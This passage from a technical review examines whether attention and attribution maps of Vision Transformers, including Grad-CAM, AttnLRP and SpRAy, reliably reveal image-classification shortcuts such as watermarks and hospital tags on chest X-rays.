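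The researchers then masked patches in the input image. Masking the highest-scoring half slightly raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k, while masking the lowest-scoring patches sharply reduced it. The background tokens resembled the class token because information about the object had spread into them, while the background pixels contributed little. Shi and colleagues call this behaviour a shortcut too, but they mean a convenient place to store information, not a spurious cue.

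Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested another common way of reading patch tokens. They applied the model's classification head to each patch token, as if it were the class token, and recorded the score for the correct class. For CLIP models, they used the similarity to a caption that names the class. They then counted the images in which the object's patches had a higher average score than the background's:

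| Model | Training | Images where the object scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | Class labels | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | No labels, classifier added later | 63.5% |
| DeiT-S/16 | Class labels | 1.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Image-text pairs | 2.0% |

For CLIP-B/16, these maps would suggest a background shortcut in nearly every image. Low accuracy does not explain the reversal, since almost all the classifiers had a top-1 accuracy above 88%. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a small one-layer transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule with different sets of weights, some of which produce normal maps and others reversed maps. Although these maps don't show attention, attention maps have the same problem, because an attention weight multiplies whatever the patch token contains by that layer.

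### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

Some patch tokens take on a different role. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several large models. In DINOv2-g, a 40-layer model trained without labels, they found that 2.37% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens (a vector's norm is its length) appeared mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

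Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on these tokens to find out what information they contained. A linear model could recover an ordinary token's position in the grid 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. However, a classifier that saw only one randomly chosen high-norm token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. They concluded that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If a patch of empty sky is bright in the attention map of an aeroplane photograph, its token may therefore hold information about the aeroplane.

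They addressed this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, the attention maps became smoother, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieved a similar effect without retraining, by finding the neurons that produce the high norms and moving their activity to an extra token.

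*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2 model and found high-norm tokens in some smaller models, including OpenCLIP-B. It also found that a patch can be bright on the attention map without having a high norm, for example in DINOv2-L. Checking token norms at the output is therefore not enough to rule out this kind of artefact.

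*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) offers a likely reason for the DINOv2-L result. In this model, the norms grow large in earlier blocks, then drop sharply in the final one. In 100 photographs, Ma, Garg and Lucey tracked the background patches that attracted more class-token attention than any patch of the object. These patches first gave unusually high attention to the class token, around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose around layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20.

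To test whether the first step caused the later ones, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could give the class token, without directly changing the class token's own attention. When they blocked this attention completely, the average norm of the affected patches fell from 523 to 124, and their total share of the class token's attention in the last layer fell from 28.6% to 11.5%. Much of the brightness on these background patches therefore came from their copying information from the class token.

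A bright patch in an attention map can also come from an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention from many other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. The first gives a head somewhere to attend when it has nothing useful to add, since its attention weights must sum to one. These sinks have value vectors close to zero, and setting the vectors to exactly zero made little difference to the model's final patch tokens. Sinks of the second kind have value vectors of normal length and add much the same vector to many tokens. Removing that contribution changed the final tokens considerably, but replacing it with the vector from another image's sink had a much smaller effect. In both cases, the bright patch gives little information about the pixels beneath it.

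According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks in Vision Transformers are concentrated in the background and along the image borders. Watermarks and hospital tags tend to be in the same places, so a sink can be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. One simple check is to move the mark. If the bright spot in the attention map stays where it was, the mark did not cause it.

### A head that attends to text on chest X-rays

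The most detailed use of attention maps to argue for a shortcut comes from medical imaging. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet photographs, not X-rays. They ran the model on 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many of them stamped with patient or hospital text.

They first looked for heads with concentrated attention, using entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its weights. An even spread over 196 patches has an entropy of about 5.3 nats. Three heads fell below 3.0: head 2 in layer 7, head 3 in layer 9, and head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10). L8H10 stood out because it gave a single patch a weight of 0.346, 68 times what an even spread would give it. The highest weight for any other head was 0.124. The patch L8H10 focused on was in the top left corner of an X-ray and contained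 part of a text label.

To see how common this was, Muhumuza and Kalenzi divided L8H10's average attention on the nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention on the central 36 patches. The central block stands in for the lungs, although it also covers much of the heart and spine. The ratio was above 2 in 123 of the 200 images (62%). It averaged 57.5 in these images and 0.77 in the rest.

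The example with a weight of 0.346 is atypical. In the 123 affected images, the corner patches had an average weight of 0.0164 each, or about 15% of the head's attention over nine patches. The very high ratios therefore partly reflect how little attention the head gave the centre.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi sorted the images by this ratio, not by whether they contained text. The corners of affected images had more local contrast than those of the other images, but no more edges. Text normally adds both, so L8H10 may also respond to other high-contrast features, such as the border of the film. They themselves describe L8H10 as a "corner-contrast detector".

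They first replaced the corner with a flat grey square. Attention on the centre rose almost eightfold, but attention on the corner also rose, apparently because the square stood out. They then used inpainting, which fills a region with texture from its surroundings. Corner attention fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention on the centre rose 1.52-fold on average in those images and barely changed (0.99-fold) in the other 42.

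This is good evidence that something in the corner attracts L8H10's attention. The rise in lung attention is harder to interpret. Because the weights sum to one, any attention that leaves the corner has to go elsewhere, and some will land on the centre. If lung attention started near zero, an increase of about half would also leave it low. Inpainting an equally large area elsewhere in the same images would show how much of the change was specific to the corner.

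**Other images and models.** On 200 X-rays from a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, L8H10 had a ratio above 2 in 158 images (79%). The same search found a similar head in DeiT-Base, with a rate of 88%, and in ViT-Large/16, with a rate of 80%. Attention to high-contrast corners therefore occurs in more than one model and more than one collection. However, the search selects the most concentrated head from the 144 or more in each model, so these rates don't describe a typical head.

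Muhumuza and Kalenzi next fine-tuned the model on X-rays to see whether the behaviour would disappear. When they updated only the last two layers, 122 of the 123 affected images remained affected. This is weak evidence that the behaviour survives fine-tuning, because the training did not change the earlier layers that determine attention in layer 8. Updating all 12 layers is a better test, and 121 of the 123 images remained affected. The total rose from 123 to 125, while the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but an increase of two images is weak support for that. They used only 200 training images, so a hospital's much larger training set could have a different effect.

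**Removing the head.** The last test measured predictions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi set L8H10's output to zero in a separate classifier that someone else had fine-tuned to distinguish five chest X-ray labels, such as pneumonia and edema. The predicted label changed in 10 of the 200 images:

| Ablation | Labels changed, affected images | Labels changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
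| L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10 and the two other concentrated heads | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Removing L8H10 did not change more predictions in the affected images, and neither did removing all three heads. If L8H10 fed tag information into the diagnosis, removing it should have changed more of them. In a second classifier, fine-tuned to detect pneumonia, removing L8H10 changed the prediction for only one of 200 images.

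### Redundant encoding or little reliance

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier encodes the tag redundantly across many parts of the network, so removing three heads leaves enough information to produce the same diagnosis. They argue that the tag signal cannot be weak, because two image edits confirmed it, and warn that it could dominate the model's predictions when a hospital with different labels uses it.

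A simpler explanation is that the classifier hardly relies on the tag. L8H10 may attend to the corner without affecting the diagnosis, in which case removing the head would affect tagged images no more than untagged ones. The ablation results fit both explanations equally well. The image edits do not distinguish between them either, because they measured how the corner affects attention, not predictions.

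The head's origin also weakens the case for a learned medical shortcut. L8H10 already attended to corners before the model was trained on X-rays or diagnoses, so it cannot have developed because hospital tags predict disease. It more likely reflects a general response to text or contrast that the model learned from photographs. A fine-tuned classifier could still come to use that response, and the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe did rely on a hospital's metal token.

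A third explanation is that L8H10 is mostly idle on X-rays. It may give the corner patch a large weight but take almost nothing from it, as in the first kind of sink that Fesser and colleagues describe. Measuring the length of the patch's value vector would test this directly. The head could be idle even if its attention to the corner is strong and shifts with the corner's content.

The three-head ablation is weaker evidence for redundancy than it appears. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two extra heads for their low entropy. Neither head gave any patch a weight above 0.1, and the published results do not show that they attend to corner text, so removing them may not remove any tag information. The samples are also small. For L8H10 alone, the comparison is between 6 changed labels out of 123 and 4 out of 77, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +6 percentage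 points. The classifier could rely modestly on the head without this test detecting it.

Removing attention heads can make a model less likely to be misled by text in photographs. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied images in which a printed word misleads CLIP, such as a photograph of one object labelled with the name of another. They ranked heads by how much of the class token's attention fell on text, then tested removing them one at a time. They selected a head for removal only if removing it improved accuracy on the misleading images and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. Removing the selected heads, at most 10.1% of a model's total, raised accuracy by up to 22.06% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes with misleading text.

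Hufe and colleagues chose candidate heads by their attention, then used predictions to decide which ones mattered. They already knew that CLIP relied on the text, because adding a word changed its answers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) likewise reduced the influence of text by shifting attention away from text patches in a subset of heads. Redundancy evidently does not always hide the effect of removing a few heads, though the X-ray classifiers could differ from CLIP in this respect.

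### An experiment that would decide

The missing step is to edit the tag and measure how the diagnosis changes. A researcher would record the predicted probabilities of a classifier fine-tuned on X-rays for images with a tag, inpaint the tag, and record them again. As a control, they would inpaint an equally large area without a tag. They would also paste tags from different hospitals onto the same scan to test whether adding a tag changes the prediction. Removing the tag from the image removes it from the input to every attention head, so redundant encoding across heads cannot hide the classifier's reliance on it.

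Repeating the test with the three heads removed would then show whether they carry the effect. Suppose that the "tag effect" is the average change in the predicted probability of pneumonia when the tag disappears, after subtracting the change in the control. The possible results, with invented numbers, would be:

| Tag effect, all heads intact | Tag effect, three heads removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
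| 0.30 | 0.28 | The classifier relies on the tag, mostly through other parts of the network |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | The classifier relies on the tag, mostly through these heads |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | The classifier hardly relies on the tag |

The first row would support Muhumuza and Kalenzi, and the third would support the simpler explanation. The third result would be convincing only if the test can detect reliance on the tag when it exists. The researcher could check this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on X-rays in which the tag predicts the diagnosis and another on X-rays with randomly assigned tags. The test should find a large tag effect in the first copy and almost none in the second.

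## Attribution maps as evidence of a shortcut

An attribution map is computed backwards from the score of one class and gives each patch or pixel a number for its contribution to that score. Unlike an attention map, it can therefore differ between classes. Most attribution methods also partly account for the value vectors and feed-forward blocks that attention maps leave out, but they do this in different ways and can rank different patches as most important.

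### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. For each input value $x_i$, it records how fast the score of class $k$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. If a score is $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.01$ and $x_2 = 5$, the gradient is 30 times larger for $x_1$, but $x_2$ contributes 0.5 to the score and $x_1$ only 0.03. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this for a linear model. In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between almost identical images, so gradient maps look noisy.

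SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image $x$, then multiplies by the difference:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_k\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The baseline can hide a shortcut. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so a black mark on a scan gets no attribution however much the model relies on it.

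Grad-CAM, which researchers developed for convolutional networks, works on a late layer instead of the pixels. In ViT-B/16, let $z_{j,c}$ be entry $c$ of patch token $j$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient for each of the 768 entries over all 196 patches, uses the averages as weights, and keeps only positive results:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial z_{j,c}}, \qquad M_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c\, z_{j,c}\Big)$$

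The classifier reads only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block do not affect the score and their gradient is zero. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore apply Grad-CAM to the normalised tokens that enter the last block. The resulting map shows where in the image the evidence lies only if each of these late tokens still represents its own patch. High-norm background tokens violate this assumption because they store information about the whole image.

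### Attention weighted by gradients

Another method combines attention weights with gradients. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, used a version that Chefer and Wolf had published with Shir Gur a year earlier. For each head, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

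$$\bar{A}_l = \mathrm{mean}_h\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial A_{l,h}} \odot A_{l,h}\Big)^{+}\Big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A large weight now counts only if increasing it would raise the score of the chosen class. To combine the layers, the method starts with the identity matrix, $R = I$, and updates it from the first layer to the last:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$$

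The map is the class token's row of the final $R$. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but the gradient makes it specific to a class. The gradient also passes through later feed-forward blocks, so the map includes their effect. Because the method discards negative products, the map cannot show evidence against the class. For example, a map for "landbird" would not show that water in the background lowers the landbird score.

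### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps that exposed the horse tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = s_k$$

This property is called conservation. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. If two inputs added 1.5 and 0.5 to an output of 2, and that output has relevance 4, the inputs receive 3 and 1.

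Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs extra rules for attention because attention multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) derives rules for each step of an attention head.

An attention head's output is a sum of products $A_{ji}V_{ip}$, where $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$ and $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector. AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value, because the product is zero if either one is zero. It applies the same rule to the products of query and key entries that form the attention scores before softmax.

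**Softmax.** The relevance that reaches the attention weights must pass back through the softmax function. Let $x_i$ be the score for token $i$ before softmax and $a_i$ the resulting weight. A linear approximation of softmax around the actual scores gives

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i\sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

The subtracted term reflects competition between tokens, because raising one weight lowers the others. Even when every score is zero, softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, so the scores cannot account for the whole output. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to a bias term. Conservation holds only if the total includes this term, so the patches' values need not add up to the class score.

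LRP passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. If it instead approximated the normalisation step around the actual input, the bias term would absorb about 99% of the relevance. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations are unreliable in Transformers.

AttnLRP traces relevance through every block back to the pixels, so it doesn't rely on Grad-CAM's assumption that a late token still represents its own patch. However, *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for Transformers, including AttnLRP, ignored positional encodings, which breaks conservation and loses relevance linked to position. This could matter for a cue like Suhail and Sethi's white square, whose position alone identified the class.

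### One head, five different maps

A small example shows how the methods can disagree. Take a model with one layer and one head, in which the class token attends to three patches. Suppose that patch $j$ has attention weight $A_j$ and that its transformed value would add $u_j$ to the "horse" score at full weight. The score is then

$$s = \sum_j A_j u_j = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.40$$

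For the gradient and Grad-CAM columns below, we treat $u_j$ as the patch token's only entry and hold the attention weights fixed. For AttnLRP, we assume pre-softmax attention scores of 1.79, 0 and 1.10, which produce these weights.

| Patch | Attention weight | $u_j$ | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
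| Mane | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.30 | −1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The attention map and the gradient map are brightest on the watermark. The gradient with respect to $u_j$ equals the attention weight here, so the gradient map adds no information beyond the attention map. The other three maps are brightest on the mane.

Grad-CAM makes the mane eight times as bright as the watermark, although the mane adds 0.40 to the score and the watermark adds 0.30. Grad-CAM averages the three gradients to 0.33 before multiplying, which discards the watermark's larger gradient. Gradient-weighted attention recovers both positive contributions exactly but leaves out the grass, which lowers the score by 0.30.

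AttnLRP divides each contribution in half, so the watermark's value and its attention weight each receive 0.15. The relevance on all three weights sums to 0.20, so the softmax rule gives the watermark's attention score $1.79 \times (0.15 - 0.6 \times 0.20) = 0.05$. Half of that goes to the watermark's key, which brings the patch's total to 0.18, and the other half goes to the class token's query.

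The sign of each attribution matters when these maps are displayed as images. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before scoring their maps. That step would make the grass the brightest patch in the AttnLRP map, so a viewer could mistake evidence against "horse" for a grass shortcut.

Even a correct division of the score among patches does not predict how much the score will change when a patch is removed. If someone deletes the watermark and the head redistributes its attention in proportion, the mane gets 0.25 of the attention and the grass gets 0.75. The score drops by 0.15 to 0.25, and that drop is half of the watermark's contribution.

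Achtibat and colleagues used removal to compare the methods on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet photographs. They replaced parts of the input with a baseline value, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. A map with high fidelity should produce a fast fall in the class score in one case and a slow fall in the other. The area between the two curves gave these results:

| Method | Area (higher is better) |
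|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, attention version | 0.27 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| Earlier LRP variant | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 |
| Earlier LRP variant with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions in linear layers. Most of the improvement comes from adding this rule to the earlier variant, and AttnLRP's new attention rules add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the γ setting remains crucial for Vision Transformers, so an AttnLRP map made with a poor setting could be much less reliable.

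Grad-CAM's low score does not necessarily apply to the version that Nishankar and colleagues use. The version in this comparison multiplies the last attention map by its gradient, while theirs is the token-based version described above.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet classifiers

Chefer and colleagues gave the main early example of relevance maps suggesting that Vision Transformers were using backgrounds. They examined the original ViT, AugReg (a ViT trained with heavier data augmentation), and DeiT, all with 16 × 16 patches. For each model, they found images where the gradient-weighted map was brightest on the background, even though the model was more than 90% confident. In other images, the map covered only a few small parts of the object.

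Some of the models' mistakes were consistent with the attribution maps. DeiT-B labelled a bus in snow as a snowplow, ViT-L labelled a porcupine near the ocean as a sea lion, and AugReg-B labelled a tank under tram cables as a tram. In each case the background is typical of the wrong label, so the mistake makes the map more convincing evidence of a shortcut. But the researchers did not remove the snow or the cables to see whether the prediction changed.

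They instead changed the models. They fine-tuned each one on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, with masks that separated object from background. The training penalised relevance on the background and, more weakly, missing relevance on the object. A third term encouraged the model to keep its original prediction. The average changes in accuracy over seven models were:

| Test set | Change, human-drawn masks | Change, automatic masks |
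|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | −0.8 points | −0.5 points |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

For ViT-B, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, but fell from 81.5% to 80.3% on ordinary ImageNet images. Classes outside the 500 improved by similar amounts, so the models had not merely memorised the new examples.

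Two results support the background explanation. Accuracy improved least on sketches, which often have no background. The background penalty also accounted for much of the gain. Without it, ViT-B reached 19.1% on ImageNet-A, and DeiT-B reached 13.2%, barely above its original 12.9%. With the penalty kept and the object term removed, ViT-B reached 24.1%.

Still, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet differ from ImageNet in more than their backgrounds, and ObjectNet varies viewpoint and rotation by design. The gains show that the relevance maps carried information useful for training, but not how much any one model relied on snow, grass or cables, or whether the map for a particular image was correct.

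Chefer and colleagues also tested a different kind of evidence, the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a confident prediction. For four random images and five random labels, they could always find a small set of pixels that made the model more than 90% confident in the arbitrary label. So even if a few background pixels are enough for a confident prediction of "snowplow", the model may not have used them to classify the original image.

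Later tests by Ghosal and colleagues and by Neuhaus and colleagues gave more direct evidence that Vision Transformers can rely on an object's surroundings. These tests did not use attribution maps of the transformers. The maps have also improved, with AttnLRP scoring more than twice as high as gradient-weighted attention in the removal test.

### Grouping many maps with SpRAy

A shortcut that affects only some images, like the horse tag, may not appear in the few maps a person opens. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) addresses this by grouping the maps of a whole class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the four patterns among their horse heatmaps.

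The method first makes a relevance map $h_i$ for every image, often at reduced resolution. It then measures the similarity of each pair of maps:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The method usually keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours, and sets the rest to zero. The result is a network in which similar maps have strong links. To find groups in it, SpRAy computes the matrix

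$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, $L$ has two eigenvalues of zero, and all images in a group get the same coordinates. Real groups have some links, so their images form loose clusters. A clustering algorithm or a person then separates them, and the person decides whether each cluster represents a sound strategy.

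SpRAy can also use relevance from a deep layer instead of from the pixels. This helps when two cues overlap, such as a colour cast and the shape of the same object, because a deep layer may represent them in different channels.

Delzer and Bender tested how accurately SpRAy could recover a known cue. All their classifiers were ResNet-18 convolutional networks trained from scratch, so the results do not directly measure SpRAy's accuracy on Vision Transformers. The original horse analysis does not measure this either, because the model with the tag shortcut was a Fisher vector model.

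For four of the five datasets, they used 1,000 images and made the cue agree with the label very strongly. The rarest combinations of cue and class had only 10 images each, eight for training and two for validation. They built two versions of each of these datasets, with one or two rare groups. The fifth dataset, ovarian follicles, kept its natural distribution. Accuracy here means the share of images in each group that SpRAy had given the correct cue label:

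| Dataset | Cue | Accuracy of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Background brightness | 82% to 100% |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 20% to 99% in one version, unusable in the other |
| Blond hair | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
| Breast tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 65% to 100% in one version, one class only in the other |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% |

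The watermark result was the most surprising, given that SpRAy's best-known success was finding a copyright tag in horse images. Among faces that were not smiling, SpRAy marked 30 images as having a bold watermark, but only six did. The watermark task was harder, though, because every face had a watermark and its opacity varied continuously, whereas a horse image either had a tag or did not.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender obtained most of their labels by plotting the images in two dimensions and drawing the boundaries by hand. They also had to choose the right layer, which was an intermediate one for background brightness and usually one near the output for the other cues. They question whether someone who did not already know the cue could have found the same groups. Heatmaps that looked worse sometimes produced better clusters.

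Some of the failures may have been discoveries of unexpected shortcuts. In the breast tissue images, SpRAy grouped several pictures by a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the blond hair dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender could not score these clusters because they had no labels for the bar or the background colour. Removing the bar or changing the background would test whether the classifiers rely on these cues.

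The study's standard is also stricter than finding a shortcut requires. Many correction methods need accurate cue labels for at least a representative sample of the images, but a person looking for a shortcut may need only one distinctive cluster. However, a cue that affects 10 of 1,000 images may not form a visible cluster, and a shortcut's errors often occur in rare cases like these.

### Thirteen methods on eight models

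In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a controlled comparison of 13 attribution methods, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for eight models: a ResNet-50, a standard ViT-B/16, and six later designs that use other forms of attention or mix attention with convolution. They ran rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, because the other models lack the class-token attention or the published rules that these methods need. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a more general form of LRP that works on the network's recorded sequence of operations, which could extend LRP to the other models.

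Their first localization test, the Pointing Game, checks whether the single brightest pixel falls inside a rectangle around the object. The rectangles covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. The results for ViT-B/16 were:

| Method | Pointing Game score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 |
| LIME | 0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 |
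| RISE | 0.73 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 |
| Input × gradient | 0.64 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 |
| Random point | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 |

LIME, occlusion and RISE hide parts of the image and measure the change in the output. VarGrad uses the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's average of gradients with a formula based on higher derivatives.

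A broad, central blob can score high in the Pointing Game. The stricter second test measures the share of the map's total brightness, or energy, that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on ViT-B/16, and no tested method averaged more than 0.60 on any model. On Swin-B, a Transformer with attention in local windows, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the Pointing Game but 0.51 on the second test. The second test covered only six gradient and Grad-CAM methods, so it does not show how AttnLRP, rollout or LIME would compare.

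Rankings also changed between models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a model with a faster form of attention. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. A method's success or failure on a convolutional network may therefore not carry over to a Transformer.

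The comparison provides little evidence about fidelity. One of its measures hides random sets of 224 input values and tests whether the change in the output matches the attribution given to those values. Every method scored close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test could not distinguish them. Each set is a tiny part of the image, so hiding it may barely affect the prediction. The removal test by Achtibat and colleagues separated the methods much more clearly.

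Attribution maps can also depend on the software used to compute them. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much tiny changes to the image altered Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16, and got an average of 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another. Anyone who uses a Grad-CAM map as evidence of a shortcut should therefore state the implementation and the layer.

### Localization and detection

A localization score measures whether an attribution map highlights the object, but a detection method needs to show what the model relies on. If a model with a shortcut relies on something other than the object, a faithful map should miss the object.

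Suppose a classifier sees 100 horse photographs. In 20 of them, it relies only on a tag outside the rectangle around the horse, and in the other 80 it relies on the horse. Perfectly faithful maps would score 0.80 in the Pointing Game. A method that outlined the horse in every photograph would score 1.00 and miss all 20 shortcuts. If the classifier relied on the tag in every photograph, faithful maps would score zero, far below the score expected from choosing points at random.

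A low score can therefore mean that the map is poor or that the model is using a shortcut. The energy scores have the same ambiguity. Grad-CAM put 44% of its energy outside the object on ViT-B/16, which could reflect coarse patches, noise, or the model actually using the background.

High scores are ambiguous too. If a large rectangle contains the watermark, the Pointing Game counts a peak on the watermark as correct. A model that uses only the object's texture could even produce a map that scores perfectly on both tests.

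To measure how well attribution maps detect a shortcut, researchers need at least one model known to rely on a cue and one known not to. A useful map should highlight the cue only in the model that relies on it. A method that locates the cue accurately may still fail this test. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that five methods highlighted a watermark in convolutional networks whether or not the watermark had predicted the class during training.

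Localization is more informative when the method stays the same and only the model changes, because any difference between the maps then reflects a change in the model. Chefer and colleagues compared their maps with object outlines before and after fine-tuning, and the share of correctly classified pixels rose from 76.3% to 82.1% for ViT-B. But the fine-tuning had trained the model to produce such maps, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model relied less on backgrounds. An AttnLRP map would be a more independent check, and swapping the backgrounds would measure the change in reliance directly.

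## Removing patches and measuring the change

Attribution maps estimate how much a patch contributes to a prediction. A more direct approach is to remove the patch, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. This measures reliance on the patch without assuming that attention weights or gradients reflect what drives the output, but it does not show which feature in the patch mattered. The removal may also disturb the model, and if other patches carry the same cue, the prediction may barely change even though the model relies on that cue.

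### Dropping a token instead of painting over it

A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it can't leave any pixels out. To remove a watermark, a researcher has to replace it with black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the region, which the network then processes as part of the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call it **missingness bias** when the replacement, rather than the loss of information, changes the prediction.

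A Vision Transformer can process an image with patches missing because its attention heads work on any number of tokens. If a researcher deletes one of the 196 patch tokens after the position vectors are added, each head spreads its weights over the remaining tokens. Those tokens keep their original position vectors, so the model still has information about where each one came from. The deletion happens before the first layer, so no other token can have picked up the patch's content. In a map of a late layer, other tokens may already contain some of that content.

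Jain and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S, a Vision Transformer of similar size. With half the patches removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the Vision Transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes. In one example, the ResNet classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while the Vision Transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

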